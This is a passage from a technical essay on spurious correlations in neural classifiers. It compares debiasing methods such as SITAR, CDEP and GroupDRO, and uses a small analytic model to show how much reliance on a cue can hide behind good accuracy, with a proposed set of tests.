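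SITAR relies on the assumption that cues correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. In the coloured digits, this is true by construction. If both values are equally common, a two-valued feature that agrees with the label with probability $q$ has a correlation of $2q-1$ with it. Colour agrees with 90% of the training labels, so its correlation is 0.8. The true digit class agrees with only 75%, because the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels, so its correlation is 0.5. Without those flips, a dimension that encoded the digit class perfectly would have a correlation of 1, and SITAR would penalize it more than colour. The method could still work if shape were spread over many dimensions, none of them strongly correlated with the label.

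Under these favourable conditions, it works very well. These are accuracies with the colours reversed:

| Training images with the usual colour | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

In the last column, no training image breaks the link between colour and label, so balanced sampling would be impossible. SITAR scored 70.8% there when the test colours matched the training data and 70.3% when they were reversed. Such a small difference is strong evidence that the network hardly relies on colour. When colour is uninformative to begin with, SITAR lowers accuracy by about four points.

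The method depends on the autoencoder separating the factors. When it mixed them, accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%. Adding equal noise to every dimension didn't help either.

Photographs are harder for SITAR. When no training images broke the correlation, it raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% for blond hair, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% for Waterbirds. Using a pre-trained network's features instead of pixels, it reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for standard training. Pal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the difficulty lies in separating factors when working from raw pixels. But the second experiment also included training images that break the correlation, which could explain much of the improvement. It also used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the model, which required some cue labels.

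On tissue images from hospitals not in the training data, SITAR scored 83.3 ± 2.1% and standard training scored 81.6 ± 0.6%, a difference too small to show much.

### What each method has to be told

| Method | Information needed for training | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| RRR, CDEP | A mask, or a rule for making one | Someone can mark the cue |
| Balanced sampling, GroupDRO | A cue label for each image | Some images break the correlation |
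| eX2L | A cue label for each image | Cue and core features are in different places |
| Petryk and colleagues | A description of the task | CLIP can find the relevant region, and the cue lies outside it |
| SITAR | Class labels only | Cues correlate most with the label, and the autoencoder separates them |

The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) also needs only class labels, on a held-out set of images. It searches a trained network for concepts that would have to become stronger or weaker to correct the network's mistakes. This can reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, but only if the network misclassifies some of the held-out images.

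Cue labels take less work than masks, but anyone who has them can also balance the groups, which is simpler than eX2L and about as good on Waterbirds. eX2L is most promising where important groups are missing from the training data, as in the hard dog task. Even there, the cue labels must divide the images differently from the class labels. In Decoy MNIST, each digit has its own shade of grey in training, so labelling images by shade groups them exactly as labelling them by digit does. The two networks would learn the same task, and the loss would not determine which one should use the square. A mask can determine this, as can a description if CLIP finds the digit.

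## How much reliance can remain behind a good accuracy score

Researchers judged most of these methods by accuracy on unbiased data, and few researchers switched the cue and counted how many answers changed. In a small model, we can calculate both measures exactly and see how much they can differ.

### A classifier with one adjustable cue

Suppose two classes are equally common, coded as $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The core features give the classifier a number $x$, which has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The cue $c$ is 1 or −1, or 0 if it is absent, and in the training data it always equals $y$. The classifier answers with the sign of

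$$x + s\,c$$

so $s$ is the weight it puts on the cue.

The model classifies a positive example correctly if $x$ is greater than $-sc$, which has probability $\Phi(1+sc)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Without the cue, accuracy is $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$, whatever $s$ is. With a reversed cue it is $\Phi(1-s)$, and with a random cue it is the average of $\Phi(1+s)$ and $\Phi(1-s)$. Switching the cue changes the answer only if $x$ lies between $-s$ and $s$, so the flip rate is $\Phi(1+s)-\Phi(1-s)$. Negative examples give the same results by symmetry.

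| $s$ | Cue as in training | Cue absent | Cue random | Cue reversed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 69.1% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 57.9% | 15.9% | 84.0% |

At $s=0.5$, when the cue is random, the classifier is only 2.9 points less accurate than one that ignores the cue, yet 24% of its answers depend on it. The cue raises accuracy by 9.2 points when it agrees with the label and lowers it by 15.0 points when it disagrees. A random cue agrees with the label half the time, so most of the effect cancels out.

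For small $s$, the two quantities are approximately

$$\text{accuracy loss} \approx 0.12\,s^2, \qquad \text{flip rate} \approx 0.48\,s$$

Halving $s$ halves the flip rate but cuts the accuracy loss to a quarter. At $s=0.1$, the loss is about 0.12 points and the flip rate is 4.8%. On the 1,821 sentences of the film-review test set, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of 0.86 points, so the loss would be too small to detect. But switching the cue would change about 88 answers. Reversing the cue is a more sensitive test than randomizing it, because it lowers accuracy by about $0.24s$, which is proportional to $s$, as the flip rate is.

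A network could plausibly add the evidence from the cue to the core evidence. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared a network's raw scores for Waterbirds images with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The score for the whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.

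### How far accuracy limits the flip rate

High accuracy with a random cue does limit reliance. Suppose someone tests every example with both values of the cue. Whenever the two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, so with an average accuracy of $A$,

$$\text{flip rate} \le 2(1-A)$$

On Decoy MNIST, 96% accuracy with random shades means that replacing one random shade with another can change at most 8% of the answers. At 81.2% accuracy, the limit is 38%, so the model could still rely heavily on the shade. Accuracy measured without the cue sets no such limit.

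Similar arithmetic applies when the core features change and the cue stays. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) studies models that judge how one sentence relates to another, where the wording of the second sentence often gives away the label. In its test pairs, the second sentence stays the same but the correct label changes. A standard model was right on 81.6% of the examples but got both members right in only 63.5% of the pairs. If the 81.6% covers both members, at least 63.2% of the pairs had to be right, so 63.5% is close to the lowest possible result at that accuracy.

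The flip rate can also fall while the cue moves the score exactly as far as before. If the mean of $x$ doubles to 2 or −2 while $s$ stays at 0.5, accuracy with a random cue rises from 81.2% to 96.3% and the flip rate falls from 24% to 6%. This happens because fewer examples are close enough to the boundary for the cue to change the prediction.

This may help explain a result in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which measures how often a model's choice in a multiple-choice test changes with the order of the options. Higher accuracy was strongly associated with a lower rate of these changes, called the flip rate (a rank correlation of −0.88), even among results where accuracy was too low to limit the flip rate.

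It therefore helps to report the average change in the score or probability as well as the flip rate. Neither measure is enough alone, because a network that halves all its scores also halves the cue's effect on them without changing its answers.

In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) measured both the change in probability and the accuracy averaged over groups. In one experiment, the cue for a tweet's sentiment was its author's race, and GPT-3 switched the cue by rewriting the race-specific wording. Training on these rewritten tweets gave the highest accuracy of the six methods, but the network relied on race *more* than after ordinary training. On rotated digits, most methods had similar accuracy, but rotation changed the probability much less with Kumar and colleagues' own method. That method penalizes this same change in probability, so the comparison favours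 it, but the change is at least a direct measure of behaviour.

### Birds on plain grey

The "cue absent" column of the table has a close match in real networks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with different links between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
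|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first and third networks differ by 53.5 points on ordinary images but by only 0.7 points on grey ones. A test without backgrounds would have missed nearly all of the problem. Pre-training probably helped these networks learn about birds even when the background was a perfect cue. The film-review LSTM, by contrast, had apparently learned little about sentiment.

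The last row shows that low accuracy is also hard to interpret. A network that has only seen birds on grey cannot have learned that waterbirds go with water, but it still loses 20 points on ordinary images, perhaps because real backgrounds are unfamiliar. Worst-group accuracy can therefore drop without a learned spurious correlation. Checking the direction of the errors would help, since a network that uses the correlation should mostly mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds and landbirds on water for waterbirds.

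Removing a cue can also bias a test. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues put a "0" or a "1" in the upper half of each image as a cue and blacked out that half for testing. They warn that the network may treat the empty half as a "1", because a "1" has fewer white pixels than a "0".

### The missing ceiling at 75.4%

CDEP raised film-review accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4% on sentences without the planted words. In the small model, this corresponds to an increase in mean core evidence from about 0.17 to 0.69, so the penalty would have made the evidence from sentiment about four times as strong. Because the test sentences lack the planted words, these accuracies don't constrain $s$. With a mean of 0.69, replacing "text" with "video" would change no answers if $s=0$ and 58% of them if $s=1$.

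The accuracy scores also don't show how much of the damage CDEP repaired, because Rieger and colleagues don't compare the LSTM trained with CDEP to the same LSTM trained on clean text.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) made this comparison in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained matched networks on clean and biased versions of the same images and defined the damage as the difference in error on clean test images. They then divided the damage into parts. The simplest way to do this is to keep the biased network's feature layers and retrain the final classifier on clean data. If the error is still higher than the clean network's, the feature layers have lost some of the core features. The rest of the damage comes from how the original classifier used the features.

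In their experiments, the early layers mostly contributed to encoding the cue and the later layers mostly to losing core features, but no single block of layers caused all the damage. The same division could show whether an attribution penalty preserves core features or only changes how the final layer uses them.

### Core features that a cue overrides or suppresses

A penalty can raise accuracy by reducing the weight on the spurious cue or by letting the network learn more about the core features. Which effect matters more depends on what an unpenalized network has already learned.

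Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn the core features but the cue overrides them. They trained a network on images of a "7" or "9" below a "0" or "1" that served as a perfect cue, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. After they retrained only its last layer on balanced data, it could tell "7" from "9" with 99% accuracy. A control network that had seen only the upper digits reached 92% after the same retraining. General features for recognizing digits therefore account for much of the result, and the remaining seven points are evidence that the first network had learned about the core features. When the lower half showed clothing or vehicles and the cue was perfect, the network trained on whole images did no better than the control, but it did better when 1% or 5% of the training images went against the cue.

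In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, while a third input is a simpler but imperfect cue. They proved that if exceptions to the cue are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough training that the network would have learned the correct rule without the cue.

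Their simplified equations for a single unit show why exceptions matter. Let $r$ be the share of training examples where the cue is wrong. The unit relies more and more on the cue until its confidence matches the cue's reliability, $1-r$. From then on, the core feature grows at a rate of

$$2r(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{r}$$

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In simulations with more exceptions, the full network eventually learned the core rule but kept separate units for the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that a network retains a strongly correlated cue after learning the core feature, whereas the trace of a weakly correlated cue fades.

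*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that ordinary training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious cue. Otherwise, training can make a pre-trained network's features worse.

When a network has learned the core features but gives the spurious cue more weight, reweighting the features can produce most of the gain in accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found this for GroupDRO. With retrained last layers on both networks, the features from GroupDRO were about as good as those from ordinary training.

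But new weights can also introduce a new form of reliance. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer of a skin-cancer network on a small balanced set. No real cancer images had coloured patches, so they pasted patches onto some:

| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
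| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The lowest accuracy in any group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell. Le and colleagues show that activation maps still highlighted the patch in some images, and conclude that the network still relied on some spurious correlations.

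The network may also have replaced one spurious cue with another during retraining. Before retraining, pasting a patch onto a cancer image made almost no difference to accuracy, though it should have lowered it if the network took every patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Afterwards, accuracy was 13 points higher on cancers with patches than on those without. The retraining set contained 60 cancer images with pasted patches, so the last layer may have learned that a pasted patch means cancer. If so, group accuracy improved partly because the test images also contained pasted patches.

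### Gains that need no attack on the cue

Anything that keeps a network from becoming very confident leaves a larger gradient for learning the core features, no matter which inputs it acts on. This probably partly explains why CDEP worked on grey squares even when its mask missed them. After a similar result in visual question answering, Shrestha and colleagues recommended also reporting training accuracy, because a model that really uses the picture should not need to get much worse on its training data.

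The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can have a similar effect. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on unbiased data by using larger steps, without a loss term that targeted the cue. The networks also used the core features more.

A penalty can look better or worse than it is if it requires a different learning rate. Rieger and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for RRR on skin images, but their general setting for that task was 0.01. This thousandfold difference may partly explain RRR's poor result there.

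The choice of settings can also produce a gain. In the small model, $s=2$ scores highest on validation data with the training cue, at 99.9%, while $s=0$ scores highest on data with a random cue. If training runs differ in $s$ for any reason, choosing the run with the best accuracy on unbiased data selects a network that relies less on the cue, even if the penalty did nothing.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested how much this choice matters. They scored candidate models on validation data with

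$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data. With $\alpha=1$, large groups count for more, as they do in ordinary accuracy, and with $\alpha=0$ all groups count equally. One of their tasks was to recognize blond hair, with gender as the cue, and blond men made up only 0.86% of the training images. If a model gets 10 points better on blond men, its score rises by less than 0.1 points at $\alpha=1$ but by 2.5 points at $\alpha=0$.

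As $\alpha$ varied from −1 to 2, accuracy on blond men changed most for three methods that use cue labels, including GroupDRO. Each model was run only once on this task, so some of the variation is probably due to chance. Still, the results show why researchers should explain how they chose λ and give the unpenalized baseline the same search on the same validation data.

Even a useless penalty can seem to help if λ is chosen on the test data. Suppose six values of λ have no effect, so six training runs differ only by chance. The best run will beat the average by about 1.27 standard deviations. The standard deviation without a penalty was 5.8 points on random words, which makes that advantage more than 7 points. This is well below CDEP's 18.8-point gain, but large enough to matter in many other comparisons. Choosing λ on separate data and then reporting fresh training runs would remove the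 advantage.

### A fuller test

No single measurement can separate these explanations, but a combination can exclude most of them:

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same network trained on clean data | A large unrepaired loss of accuracy | Whether the penalized network uses the cue |
| Cue absent | Failure to learn the core features | Any amount of reliance |
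| Cue random | A flip rate above twice the error rate | Reliance below that limit |
| Cue reversed | Strong reliance in the original direction | Use of the cue in the opposite direction |
| Flip rate | Frequent changes of answer with this cue | Constant answers, other cues, and smaller effects on the probability |
| Worst-group accuracy | A good average that hides a very poor group | Reliance too weak to cause many errors, and which errors matter most |
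| Wrong mask of the same size | A gain that does not depend on marking the cue | How much reliance remains |
| Deleting the cue before ordinary training | The possibility that simple deletion works as well | Whether the penalty helps where deletion is impossible |
| Explanation method not used in training | A change in the penalized attributions alone | Whether the second method is accurate |
| λ chosen without unbiased data | A gain that depends on information users lack | Whether a better λ exists |

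For the first row, a good result is that the penalized network is about as accurate as the clean network. For the wrong mask, a good result is that the gain disappears, and this test should use a separate search for λ. For deletion, a good result is that training with the penalty does better than ordinary training on the cleaned data.

A test with a reversed cue needs to be paired with a test with a random cue. In the small model, a classifier with $s=-0.5$ scores 93.3% when the cue is reversed, higher than a classifier that ignores the cue, because it has learned to use the cue backwards. When the cue is random, it scores 81.2%, the same as a classifier with $s=0.5$.

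The flip rate is the easiest measure to add in many of these experiments, because it requires no labels and no further training, only a second prediction for each test example.

Good results on one cue may not extend to others. Shrestha and colleagues built a digit task with seven cues, including digit colour and background texture, each of which matched the label in 70% of the training images. When they gave GroupDRO labels for one cue at a time, it relied less on that cue but still used others. Its average accuracy was 27.2%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training.

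Natural cues are harder to switch than planted ones. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) begins with a check that needs no editing. It takes training examples that have a suspected cue but not the label that usually goes with it, and compares how often the model predicts that usual label with the rate when the cue is absent. The small model with $s=0.5$ would label 30.9% of negative examples as positive when the positive cue is present and 15.9% when it is absent. About 100 examples of each kind would usually be enough to detect this difference.

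Examples with the cue may also differ from those without it in other ways, so *UNMASK* compares the two groups and then uses edited versions of the text. Nobody can reliably edit cues such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, so for these a comparison between groups may be the best evidence available.
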